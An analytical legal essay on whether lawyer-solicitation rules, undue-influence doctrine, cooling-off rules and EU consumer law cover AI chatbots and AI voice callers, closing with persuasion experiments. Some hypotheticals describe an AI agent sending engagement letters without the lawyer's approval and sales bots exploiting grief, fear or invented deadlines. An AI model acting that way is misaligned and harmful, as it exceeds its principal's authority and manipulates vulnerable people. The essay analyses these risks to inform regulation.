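Local regulators had been moving this way for years. In 2011 the North Carolina State Bar considered a service that put a "Click Here to Chat Live" button on a law firm's website. Sometimes a pop-up window or a recorded voice also offered help. A visitor who clicked reached a human operator, who asked scripted screening questions and emailed the firm a transcript. Some firms paid only for transcripts in which the visitor had left contact details.

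The bar accepted that this was real-time electronic contact, which its rule then prohibited if the lawyer started it. It allowed the service because the visitor had started the contact by coming to the website and could ignore the button. It quoted a 2010 Philadelphia Bar Association opinion in which a committee considered whether the recipient could "turn off" the lawyer. The committee thought everyone had learned by then that an email or a chat comment needs no instant reply.

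The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Regulation of Lawyer Advertising Committee Supplemental Report* (2016) used these opinions to argue for changing the model rule. The association argued that people can ignore a chat message without feeling rude, whereas they might feel rude ignoring a visitor or a caller. A chat also leaves a written record, and nobody is trapped in a chat room as Ohralik's client was in her hospital bed. Citing *Edenfield*, the association concluded that a total ban is justified only where circumstances invite overreaching, and that typed messages do not create such circumstances. Its position on video was less clear, since one passage treats a Skype call as a telephone call and would ban it, while another lists video among the contacts that should not be banned. The ABA settled the question by including "visual or auditory" contact in its ban.

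The argument works well for the first message. Someone who gets an unwanted text from a lawyer can delete it, just as she could throw away a letter. The argument works less well once she has answered, told the sender what happened to her, and received a reply that ends with a question. She can still close the window, but she is now in a conversation, unlike someone who has received a letter. Ohio's disciplinary board noticed this problem in 2013, when it let lawyers text prospective clients only if the text did not start a live exchange. The ABA's comment has no such condition, unless a regulator reads one into "easily disregard".

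The change also had little evidence behind it. In 2014 the association surveyed bar regulators, and those in the 34 jurisdictions that replied said complaints about lawyer advertising were rare and came mostly from other lawyers. But the survey was about advertising, and the ABA's model rule still banned real-time electronic solicitation at the time. Even if the survey had covered such solicitation, a low number of complaints would not show that it is harmless, because lawyers were mostly forbidden to do it.

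### Messages on a personal phone

Critics of the 2018 change say it underestimates how hard phone messages are to ignore. Unlike a letter, a text arrives on a device that its owner carries all day, and it usually has no subject line that would let her set it aside unread. In a 2015 experiment in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, even when people tried to ignore a ring or buzz, it disrupted their attention to a demanding task about as much as using the phone did.

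This is decent evidence that texts intrude, but it is little evidence about whether they pressure people. The experiment measured attention to a task, and nobody in it had to decide whether to hire a lawyer. A text from a dentist would be just as distracting. So the finding might help a state defend a privacy rule like Florida's 30-day wait, but not a rule against pressure. Experiments on typed AI conversation bear more directly than studies of ringtones on whether typed conversation can pressure people.

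### An AI voice on the telephone

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 501* (2022) applies the 2018 rule to a simple case. A lawyer uses a list from the sheriff to telephone people arrested in the past week and offer his services. The ABA's ethics committee readily found a violation because the lawyer started the contact, aimed it at particular people who needed a lawyer, spoke to them live, and did so for money.

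If an AI voice system makes the calls instead, it is unclear whether the contact is still "person-to-person", but every other element stays the same.

The rule's plain words suggest that a chatbot's phone call is not person-to-person contact, since only one person is on the line. The comments also describe a human encounter, referring to a "trained advocate" and "the lawyer's presence". The older version of the rule permitted recorded messages, so the ABA has not always treated a voice on the telephone as enough to trigger the ban.

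On the other side, Comment 2 lists "live telephone" contact by name, and an AI call that responds to the person is live in a way that a recording is not. The person called has as little time to reflect as she would with a human caller. The history also supports treating AI calls as live contact, because Gleason explained the new wording as a way to permit texts and tweets and did not mention talking machines. The ABA seems to have been separating calls from texts, and if it excluded AI calls from the ban, it seems to have done so by accident.

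A disciplinary board could adopt either reading. The second fits the rule's purpose better, but a lawyer facing suspension can fairly object that the rule does not give clear enough notice. Typed AI is an easier case under the model rule, because Comment 2 puts chat outside the ban whether a human or a machine writes it, and however fast the replies come.

Some limits apply to every medium. A lawyer may not solicit anyone who has asked to be left alone, or use coercion, duress or harassment. In 2018 the ABA added that a truthful statement is misleading if it would make a reasonable person think they must act when they don't have to. That would cover a bot that invents a deadline, but not one that is only persistent and charming.

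### States that use other words

Many states have not adopted the 2018 text. AILA lists Alaska, Arkansas, California and Delaware among those that keep "real-time electronic contact", and the District of Columbia has no equivalent rule. Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 7.3* also uses the older phrase. Pennsylvania now uses the new one, according to Justia's copy of its regulations, so the wording that the Philadelphia committee interpreted is no longer in the state's rule. North Carolina also follows the new model, but the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 7.3 Direct Contact with Potential Clients* defines solicitation as a communication "initiated by the lawyer" and omits the ABA's words "or on behalf of".

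The *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*, in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics's 2025 text, go further than the old model by restricting telephone, social media and other electronic contact that a lawyer starts in a "live or electronically interactive manner". That phrase does not require a human at the other end. Oregon stopped regulating the medium in 2018. Its test is instead whether the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the person is in no state to exercise reasonable judgment about hiring a lawyer.

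The table shows how each wording would probably apply to a bot that contacts an injured stranger for a law firm's profit.

| Wording | Typed chat that the bot starts | AI voice call |
|---|---|---|
| ABA 1983: almost any approach to a particular person | Banned | Banned |
| ABA 2002: "real-time electronic contact" | Banned | Banned |
| ABA 2018: "live person-to-person contact" | Allowed | Unclear |
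| Texas: "live or electronically interactive" | Banned | Banned |
| Oregon: the person's state of mind | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |

A legislator who wants to cover AI could therefore borrow existing language from Texas, though that language also covers much harmless chat.

### Who answers for the bot

The model rule covers communications "by or on behalf of" a lawyer, so a firm cannot avoid the ban by hiring someone else to solicit. Formal Opinion 501 gives the example of a lawyer who pays a marketing company a flat monthly fee for clients. The company's employees lurk in chat rooms for survivors of air disasters and their families, identify them and telephone them. The lawyer tells the company that he doesn't know or care what it is doing, and he keeps taking the clients after he learns about the calls. The American Bar Association's committee concluded that he was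 responsible for the solicitation and for failing to train the company in the rules.

These duties assume that the helper is a person. Under the committee's reading, a lawyer violates the rules through someone else only if he knows what that person is doing and in some way requests or authorizes it. Deliberately not asking counts as knowledge. This is fair to a lawyer whose paralegal does something he never imagined, but it could give a lawyer who uses a bot an odd excuse. If he never reads the transcripts, he might say he did not know the bot had pressed a widow to sign. The excuse fails if the bot is a tool, like a printed letter, because its words are then his own.

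The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) applies many of the standards for supervising nonlawyer assistants to AI, although the bar's supervision rule defines such an assistant as "a person". Under the opinion, the lawyer is ultimately responsible if a chatbot misleads prospective clients or communicates in an "inappropriately intrusive or coercive" way. Oregon's bar also holds lawyers responsible for the chatbots they use. According to *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar's blog NWSidebar, Oregon has lawyers supervise the company that provides the bot and does not treat the bot itself as an assistant. Florida's approach seems better for clients because it starts from what the bot did to them, but the Florida opinion is advisory and not binding.

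A general-purpose assistant that recommends a law firm without any arrangement with the firm resembles a banker in Formal Opinion 501 who gives a lawyer's name to customers. The opinion did not count that as solicitation, since the lawyer did not control what the banker said or whether he said anything. Payment from the firm would change the analysis, because lawyers generally may not pay for recommendations.

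### Who opened the chat

Most law firm chatbots respond to people who visit a website. Under the model rule, a reply to a request for information is not solicitation, so the ban does not apply. The same is true of incoming telephone calls. Advocate Magazine's *AI disruption and the death of the call center* promotes an AI receptionist for law firms that is "empathetic" and can take hundreds of calls at once. Because the callers contact the firm, other rules govern the receptionist's sales technique.

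This follows footnote 24 of *Ohralik*, in which Powell distinguished clients who seek out a lawyer, on the ground that they choose the time and can prepare. A person who looks up a law firm after a crash has roughly done this, but the opinions on law firm websites do not settle how the rules apply to someone who opens a chat for another reason and so has not sought out a lawyer.

The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1294* (2026) concerns a closer case, in which people use a platform to record their experiences at work. With the user's consent, an algorithm monitors the entries, scores them and identifies possible legal claims, such as discrimination. Employment lawyers see the entries without names and can spend prepaid credits to request contact. The platform then tells the user that a lawyer would like to speak to her and asks whether it may share her details.

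The committee held that the lawyer's call to a user who agrees to it is not solicitation, because she has in effect requested it, but it attached conditions. Before users write anything confidential, the platform must tell them clearly that lawyers will see it, and a notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. The platform may not recommend a lawyer and must choose among lawyers by neutral criteria that it discloses. The lawyer's payment may not depend on whether the user hires him.

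These conditions remove much of the incentive to press the user, who can leave the platform's question unanswered for a week. The committee's reasoning is less consistent. It said that the platform's message to the user was not sent on the lawyer's behalf, yet a footnote describes the platform as effectively the lawyer's agent when it gathers her information. It is hard to see why the platform would stop being his agent when it then asks her to talk to him.

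Two older New York opinions suggest a better test. In *Ethics Opinion 899* (2011), the New York State Bar Association let lawyers answer general legal questions in real-time chat rooms but not solicit there. If someone asked to retain the lawyer, the lawyer could send that person a private proposal. In *Ethics Opinion 1049* (2015), it let a lawyer reply to someone who had posted a request for a lawyer to get in touch, in the manner that person had invited. Under both opinions, what the person asked for matters more than who spoke first. By that test, if a woman opens a chat to ask how to get a police report and the bot turns to a sales pitch, it is soliciting her, because she did not ask for one.

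### A bot told to win clients

Florida's bar requires lawyers to tell prospective clients that they are talking to an AI program, not to a lawyer or an employee of the firm. It also warns against an "overly welcoming" chatbot that gives legal advice or is slow to identify itself. Such disclosure takes little effort and, after *Zauderer*, is fairly safe from legal challenge. But it doesn't tell prospective clients what the firm has set the chatbot to achieve.

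The central example in the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) is an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task through steps no human has specified. A lawyer gives it the goal "engage a person to become a client". The system creates one sub-agent to collect the person's information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. If sending the letter would further the goal, the system might send it without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, an attorney-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the person may become a client without the lawyer knowing about them.

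The bar also warned that a chatbot may fail to recognize an impaired physical, emotional or mental state that a human would notice, but it cited no test of this. The problem comes as much from text chat as from the chatbot, since a human typing in a chat window could not have seen that Carol McClintock was in traction either. Still, the warning exposes a weakness in Oregon's rule, which depends on what the lawyer knows or should know about the person. A lawyer who leaves the conversation to a chatbot may know very little.

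A more capable system creates the opposite danger, because it may detect from a woman's messages that she is frightened and use her fear to pursue its goal of signing her up. Better detection protects her only if the system must stop selling once it detects her fear.

The Oregon State Bar recommends that lawyers approve an AI agent's autonomous actions, review its chats promptly, and interview each prospective client before forming or proceeding with a lawyer-client relationship. The interview would probably protect the client more than a disclosure would, because it comes between the chat and the contract and gives a human a chance to notice a problem. But it also exposes the client to a trained advocate who wants the fee, and the bar does not ask the lawyer to wait a day before calling.

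## Undue influence and high-pressure sales law

A bar rule against solicitation is meant to prevent a conversation, so it doesn't help someone who has already signed a contract. Contract law lets that person undo the deal if they can prove undue influence. Sales law usually allows the conversation but sets rules in advance, such as giving any buyer a few days to cancel. These laws apply whether or not the seller holds a professional license, so companies that sell through chatbots are already subject to parts of both.

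### A resignation after forty hours awake

Donald Odorizzi taught elementary school in California. On June 10, 1964, police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for forty hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said that if he resigned immediately, they would keep the matter quiet and he could still find a teaching job elsewhere, but that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest. He signed a resignation on June 11. A court dismissed the charges in July, and the district refused to take him back.

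Odorizzi sued to undo his resignation, and the trial court dismissed the case. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), Justice Macklin Fleming of the California Court of Appeal revived it solely on the ground of undue influence, which he described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence does not require a lie. Fleming found no duress, because the district had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings and could lawfully threaten to do so. He also found that Odorizzi had not properly alleged fraud and that neither side had been mistaken about the facts.

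Fleming divided it into two elements, a person who is unusually susceptible and a stronger party who applies excessive pressure. The weakness can be temporary, and exhaustion or grief may be enough. Excessive pressure is harder to define, because the law generally lets people persuade each other. Fleming gave the example of a woman who buys a dress on impulse and later finds that it is less fashionable than she thought. She cannot undo the sale just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles". To separate this from what happened to Odorizzi, he listed seven signs that tend to accompany overpersuasion:

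1. The parties discuss the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. They complete it in an unusual place.
3. The stronger side insists on finishing at once.
4. It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
5. Several people persuade one.
6. The weaker party has no outside adviser.
7. The stronger side says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

The seven elements don't all have to be present. Fleming wrote that persuasion may be excessive if "a number of these elements" occur together, but he didn't say how many.

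His examples help clarify the threshold. In a Michigan case, a real estate broker arrived at a landowner's house with four other people at one in the morning and told her that an airport deal would collapse unless she signed a commission agreement then and there. In a California case that closely resembles *Ohralik*, an agent spent two hours at the bedside of a woman in a hospital cast, persuading her to give up her injury claim for a small sum. She signed to make him leave. The courts set both agreements aside.

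Fleming also described how the school district could have obtained Odorizzi's resignation fairly. The superintendent could have called him to the office a day or two later, explained the same choice, and told him to get advice and come back the next day. The district would still have wanted him gone and his alternatives would have been just as bad, but he would have had time to think and someone to ask. This supports Powell's emphasis in *Ohralik* on reflection and outside advice, although the two judges addressed different legal questions.

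The court held only that Odorizzi's allegations, if true, were enough for his case to go to trial. It did not find that they were true. Fleming also acknowledged that courts had rarely set aside a bargain when the party who applied pressure had told no lies.

Wanda Lou Holbert might have had trouble proving undue influence under this test. She was just out of the hospital and agreed on the spot, but Ohralik came alone, and the Supreme Court mentioned no threat about delay and no advice against calling another lawyer. A court could have ruled either way, so anyone who thinks Ohralik should have lost has a reason to prefer a preventive rule.

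### Abuse of trust

The other form of undue influence depends on the relationship between the parties. The main American statement of it is section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute that courts may adopt. It defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. The victim may cancel the contract.

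RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, gives examples of undue influence in which a child takes advantage of an infirm parent, a doctor of a patient, or a lawyer of an uninformed client. Whether the persuasion was unfair depends on factors such as how bad the bargain was and whether the victim could get independent advice.

Odorizzi could not easily have used this route. Fleming held that employment alone does not create a relationship of trust, least of all when the two sides are negotiating to end it. But he held that no such relationship is needed when someone takes unfair advantage of another's weakness or distress. A stranger can therefore exert undue influence in California, whereas section 177 would require proof that the stranger had dominated the victim.

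Normally the person who wants to escape a contract has to prove undue influence. But according to Page's *Presumptions Of Undue Influence*, part of an older contracts treatise, most American states presume it when the dominant party in a confidential relationship gains an advantage from the deal. Australian law has a similar presumption. Once the weaker party proves the relationship, the stronger party must show that the weaker one acted voluntarily and understood what she was doing, according to the CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence*.

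Some courts also require proof that the pressure targeted the particular decision. In a case about a will, the Supreme Court of California held that "mere general influence, however strong and controlling", is not enough. Proof that someone had an opportunity and a motive to influence the person making the will is not enough either. That person might depend completely on someone else and still have made up her own mind about the will.

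Sometimes the persuader is not the other party to the contract. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* describes how a woman with a known history of psychiatric illness sold land for far too little. The people who persuaded her were secretly acting for the buyers, and she had no independent legal advice. The court adopted the section 177 definition and let her undo the sale. If the persuaders had been unconnected to the buyers, section 177 would have protected buyers who paid for the land in good faith and had no reason to know about the pressure.

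### California's test for elder abuse

In 2014 California adopted a more detailed definition for cases about elder abuse and inheritance. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* gives the text of section 15610.70, which defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider four factors:

- **Vulnerability.** The evidence can include illness, injury, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it.
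- **Apparent authority.** A family member, health professional, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert may have it.
- **Tactics.** Examples are control over someone's access to information, sleep or contact with others; affection or intimidation; and haste or secrecy in changing property rights.
- **Fairness of the result.** A court can look at what the victim lost, what she got in return, and whether the deal departed from her earlier intentions.

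An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. Judges must consider all four factors, but Quinn and Heisler explain in their training slides, *Undue Influence* (2019), that not all four need to be present and that none outweighs the others.

Both this list and Fleming's include haste and inappropriate times, but this newer list also includes affection, isolation and claims of expertise. It therefore describes slow persuasion much better. For example, a caregiver can spend a year making herself indispensable to an old man without ever mentioning a deadline.

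The statute has limited reach, however. *Establishing a Conservatorship Based Upon Undue Influence* lists three definitions used in California, and the one for contracts is still section 1575 of the Civil Code, which Fleming applied in *Odorizzi*. A healthy forty-year-old who regrets buying something from a chatbot would have to rely on that older definition.

### What a chatbot's user could prove

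Suppose a woman opens a funeral company's chat window at two in the morning, three days after her husband's death. The chatbot tells her that the price will rise at dawn and that she has no time to ask her son. She buys the most expensive plan. Her claim looks strong because she was grieving, the hour was unusual, and the company demanded an immediate decision and discouraged her from taking advice. Her lawyer could look for most of Fleming's signs in the written transcript, if the company has kept it.

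If the chatbot never mentions a deadline, but asks about her husband and kindly answers all her doubts for two hours, she may still buy the same plan. In that case, only two factors from Fleming's list remain, the hour and the absence of an adviser, and she chose the hour. The company will point out that she could have closed the window, while the woman in the hospital cast could not leave. Fleming drew his list from persuaders who had to get a signature before the other person recovered or called someone, whereas a chatbot can wait.

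She could instead argue that she trusted the chatbot. That argument would probably fail if the chatbot was plainly a shop's sales tool, because a customer is not usually justified in assuming that a salesperson puts her welfare first. It would be stronger if she had consulted the chatbot for months about her health and money, particularly if its maker advertised it as being on her side. A court would still have to decide that a confidential relationship can exist between a user and the company behind a chatbot. If it did, it could presume undue influence and make the company prove that she had decided freely.

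A merchant can probably keep the sale under section 177 if it has no connection with the assistant's maker and the assistant merely recommended it. The buyer has a better argument for undoing the sale, based on *Russo v. Miller*, if the merchant paid for the recommendation.

Undue influence is hardest to prove for a person with no special weakness. Fleming accepted in principle that someone of normal capacities can be the victim of extraordinary force, but an individual buyer would struggle to show that she was. Suppose 30 of every 100 people buy a product after reading a leaflet, and 40 of every 100 buy it after talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot puts off nobody who would have bought from the leaflet, the conversations caused 10 of the 40 sales, but none of the 40 buyers can show that she was one of the 10. The figures alone also would not show whether the chatbot pressured the extra buyers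 or just explained the product better.

Undue influence law is most useful for large, unusual transactions with an obviously vulnerable person. It is little help to someone who has lost $200, because a lawsuit would cost more, and no help to someone a chatbot has talked into changing her vote, because there is no contract to undo.

### Three business days to cancel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with small purchases differently. In 1972 it adopted a cooling-off rule for door-to-door sales after collecting five kinds of complaints. Salesmen used deception to get inside the house, applied high pressure once there, misrepresented their products, and charged high prices for poor goods. Many householders also considered the uninvited visit a nuisance.

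The U.S. Supreme Court cited these findings in *Ohralik*, along with a 1969 empirical study of direct selling in the *UCLA Law Review*, when it called Ohio's fears about lawyers "well founded". But the FTC let door-to-door selling continue and gave buyers until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel for any reason. The same evidence could therefore support a much milder rule than the ban Powell upheld.

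When the buyer signs, the seller must tell her aloud that she has the right to cancel and give her two copies of a cancellation form. The contract must be in the same language as the sales pitch. If the buyer cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund her.

The rule originally covered purchases of $25 or more. In 2015, to account for inflation, the FTC raised the minimum to $130 for sales at temporary locations, such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. It kept the $25 minimum for sales in the buyer's home, where it considered the risk of pressure greater.

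Under the FTC's rule, a buyer can invite a salesman to her home and still have three days to cancel, with exceptions for some emergencies and for repairs she has requested. The FTC evidently thought that a buyer who had asked for a demonstration could still face undue pressure once the salesman was in her home. In footnote 24 of *Ohralik*, by contrast, Powell treated the client's choice to seek out a lawyer as critical.

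The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and the agency's advice to consumers says sales made entirely online are excluded too. The rule also covers only sales that a seller or representative "personally solicits." A homeowner who buys a $3,000 water filter from a salesman at her kitchen table therefore has three days to cancel. The federal rule doesn't give her that right if she buys the filter at the same table from an AI voice on her phone, although state law might.

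### Telephone sales and artificial voices

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule lets telephone sellers call homes only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. and requires them to say promptly who is selling and that the call is a sales call. They may not threaten or intimidate people, or phone repeatedly to annoy them. They also may not call anyone who has asked them not to, and generally may not call anyone on the national Do Not Call list.

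A second set of rules comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The FCC's rules require written consent for sales calls. Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so a mass campaign can become very expensive.

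The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That is clearer than the ABA's phrase "live person-to-person contact", which may or may not cover an AI voice. For calls, federal law treats the absence of a human as a reason for more regulation. But the FCC's ruling became less secure after *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that trial courts in private lawsuits under the act do not have to accept the FCC's reading of it. A court could still agree with the FCC, because the ordinary meaning of "artificial" suggests that it covers a synthetic voice.

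Both sets of rules mostly control how a seller reaches someone. Once a person has agreed to receive calls, perhaps by ticking a box on a website months earlier, the rules put few limits on how hard an AI caller may press her. It must not lie or threaten, but it may keep answering her objections until she has none left. The restriction on artificial voices also does not cover calls she makes herself or typed chats on a seller's website.

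### Fourteen days in Europe

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives buyers a broader right to cancel, called a right of withdrawal. It covers contracts made at a distance, including by telephone or online, as well as those made away from the seller's business premises. The stated reasons are that a distance buyer cannot inspect the goods before buying, and that a buyer at home or in the street may face surprise or psychological pressure.

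| | FTC cooling-off rule | EU right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cancel | 3 business days | 14 calendar days |
| Clock starts | At the sale | On delivery for goods; at the contract for services |
| Sale entirely by telephone or online chat | Excluded | Included |
| Small purchases | Excludes sales under $25 at home and under $130 elsewhere | Countries may exempt sales of up to €50 away from business premises |
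| If the seller does not explain the right | A violation of the rule | Up to 12 more months to cancel |

A buyer in the EU can usually cancel a purchase made through a chatbot within 14 days, whether or not anyone applied pressure. Exceptions include custom-made goods, hotel bookings for particular dates, and digital content that the buyer has agreed to receive immediately. These exceptions make sense for goods that are hard to resell, but they also cover some products that a chatbot could easily sell in one conversation.

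Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide an electronic withdrawal function, in effect a cancel button. A customer buying financial services at a distance and dealing with an automated tool such as a chatbot may ask for a human before she signs. This lets her interrupt the pitch, but she has to think of asking, and the human works for the same company.

### Why so few buyers cancel

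A right to cancel protects people only if they use it or if it makes sellers behave better. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses whose customers had such a right to find out whether they used it. Most businesses reported that customers rarely or never cancelled. Those that mentioned the right aloud as well as in writing reported more cancellations, which suggests that many buyers do not read the notice.

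Sovern concluded that written notice gives consumers largely illusory protection. The survey is reasonable evidence that cancellations are rare, but it relied on what businesses said about their own customers, and it cannot show how many buyers wanted to cancel. Some were presumably happy with their purchases. Cancellations might also be rare because a cooling-off period discourages high-pressure selling, since a seller who bullies people into signing risks losing the sale. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare cancellations and regret between customers who faced pressure and similar customers who did not.

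Unhappy buyers might keep what they bought for several psychological reasons. People tend to value things more once they own them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in 1990, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much money to sell it as other students would pay for one. Cancelling also takes effort and means admitting a mistake, possibly to a salesman the buyer likes.

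Sellers can discourage customers from using their cooling-off rights. In *Influence* (1984), the psychologist Robert Cialdini reported that some door-to-door companies responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. An encyclopedia company's training program described this as a way to stop customers from backing out, because people try to live up to what they have written down. A chatbot could use a similar tactic by asking a buyer to type out why the product is right for her, then sending her words back to her the next morning.

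People sometimes use a right to return goods to correct a decision that was influenced by how they felt at the time. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang analyzed catalog orders for cold-weather items in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). Buyers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. Apparently some had bought a coat because they felt cold that day, and later changed their minds.

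This is stronger evidence than a survey of sellers because it uses actual orders and returns, and buyers do not control the weather. But the effect is small, and nobody had talked these customers into buying. Returning a coat you don't need is also easier than telling a friendly salesman that you have changed your mind. The study shows that buyers use a return period to reverse some hasty purchases, but Sovern's survey suggests that they reverse few of those made face to face.

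Under an ordinary cooling-off period, a buyer who does nothing remains bound, so the seller benefits when buyers forget to cancel or are too embarrassed to. The Consumer Rights Directive lets EU countries reverse this default for telephone sales by providing that a consumer is bound only after she has signed the offer or sent her written consent. The drawback is that people who do want the product have to take another step to get it, and some will forget.

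### Aggressive practices in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) also prohibits aggressive selling by any trader to consumers, in any medium. Under article 8, a practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to. The practice must also cause her, or be likely to cause her, to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.

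The directive's definition of undue influence differs from the American ones. It covers exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists factors to consider, including the timing, location and persistence of the practice, threatening language, obstacles to leaving a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

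An annex bans some practices outright, so an authority does not have to prove their effect. A trader may not make persistent unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media, or tell a consumer that his job depends on her buying. He also may not falsely claim that an offer will end very soon to rush her decision. This last ban would cover the funeral chatbot's deadline if the company had made it up.

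Article 8 largely avoids the problem of the 40 buyers, because an authority can act on a practice's likely effect on the average consumer without showing which buyers it affected. An experiment comparing a chatbot with a leaflet would therefore be useful evidence. But the authority would also have to prove harassment, coercion or the exploitation of a position of power, and a chatbot can outsell a leaflet without any of these, by being clear and polite.

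In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Polish phone company that sent couriers to customers with contracts to sign while the courier waited. The court held that this was not automatically aggressive if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for example by saying that any delay would mean worse terms. As in *Edenfield*, having to answer someone who was waiting was not enough by itself.

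In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian lender had offered customers personal loans and unrelated insurance at the same sitting. The Italian authority wanted seven days between the two signatures. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but it did not treat every joint offer as aggressive. It allowed an authority that has found a practice unfair to require a reasonable period for reflection between the two contracts. Unlike a cooling-off period, this delay comes before the second signature, so a customer who has lost interest does not have to do anything to avoid the second contract.

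### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every EU country. It would keep the existing rules on aggressive practices and add new ones for digital selling. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

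Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A new blacklist would prohibit ten deceptive designs outright. These include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Depending on the final wording, this could stop a sales chatbot from repeatedly asking after a customer has said no.

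The proposal also changes the description of vulnerable consumers. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied and points out that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. The new wording would probably protect Odorizzi after his arrest, but it is less clear that it would protect someone who is merely tired and lonely, as many people are when they talk to chatbots.

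Article 17, one of two other articles that mention AI more directly, recognizes that certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default and rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. She compares the likely result to cookie banners. Sovern's findings give some support to her criticism, since an off switch also relies on the consumer to act.

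Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the consumer could choose to confirm every purchase, some, or none. But if the assistant's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the provider must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever she chose earlier. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

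This would address the seller's financial interest, the last of Powell's seven reasons, better than most American rules do. It would do less about haste, unless the final text requires a delay between the disclosure and the confirmation. Without a delay, a consumer could read the notice and confirm within seconds after an hour of persuasion.

The proposal would let countries keep stricter rules on doorstep selling, as they can now. The 2005 directive otherwise sets both a minimum and a maximum level of protection, and the Commission wants the regulation to make national rules more uniform. If the final text keeps that approach, a country could probably restrict a salesman who visits someone at home more tightly than a chatbot that sells to the same person there.

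## What experiments show about persuasion by live AI conversation

Whether chatbots should face the same limits as door-to-door salesmen depends partly on how persuasive chatbots are, and courts have mostly guessed at how persuasive any live speaker is. Chatbots are easier to study than salesmen because a researcher can have the same chatbot talk to thousands of people, randomly assign others to read a message instead, and keep a transcript of every conversation.

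Several teams have run experiments on persuasion by live AI conversation. Most measured political opinions, which provide only indirect evidence about sales, and only some compared conversation with writing.

### Chat against a short message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest comparison of AI conversation with written messages. Almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part. Typically, a participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade her, and rated the statement again. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that an AI had written. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than the message did, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 percentage points, or 52%.

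This is strong evidence that a chat is more persuasive than a short message. But the average conversation lasted nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so the conversations could cover more material.

The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. As a rough estimate, ten to twelve extra claims would therefore account for the whole difference between chat and message. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, but one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to argue with facts. Extra information therefore probably explains part of the advantage of conversation, and could explain nearly all of it for the models that make the most claims. But the 0.3 pp figure is a correlation. Settling the question would require giving one group of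 readers everything the AI says in a nine-minute chat, which the researchers did not do.

### Chat against a leaflet or a video

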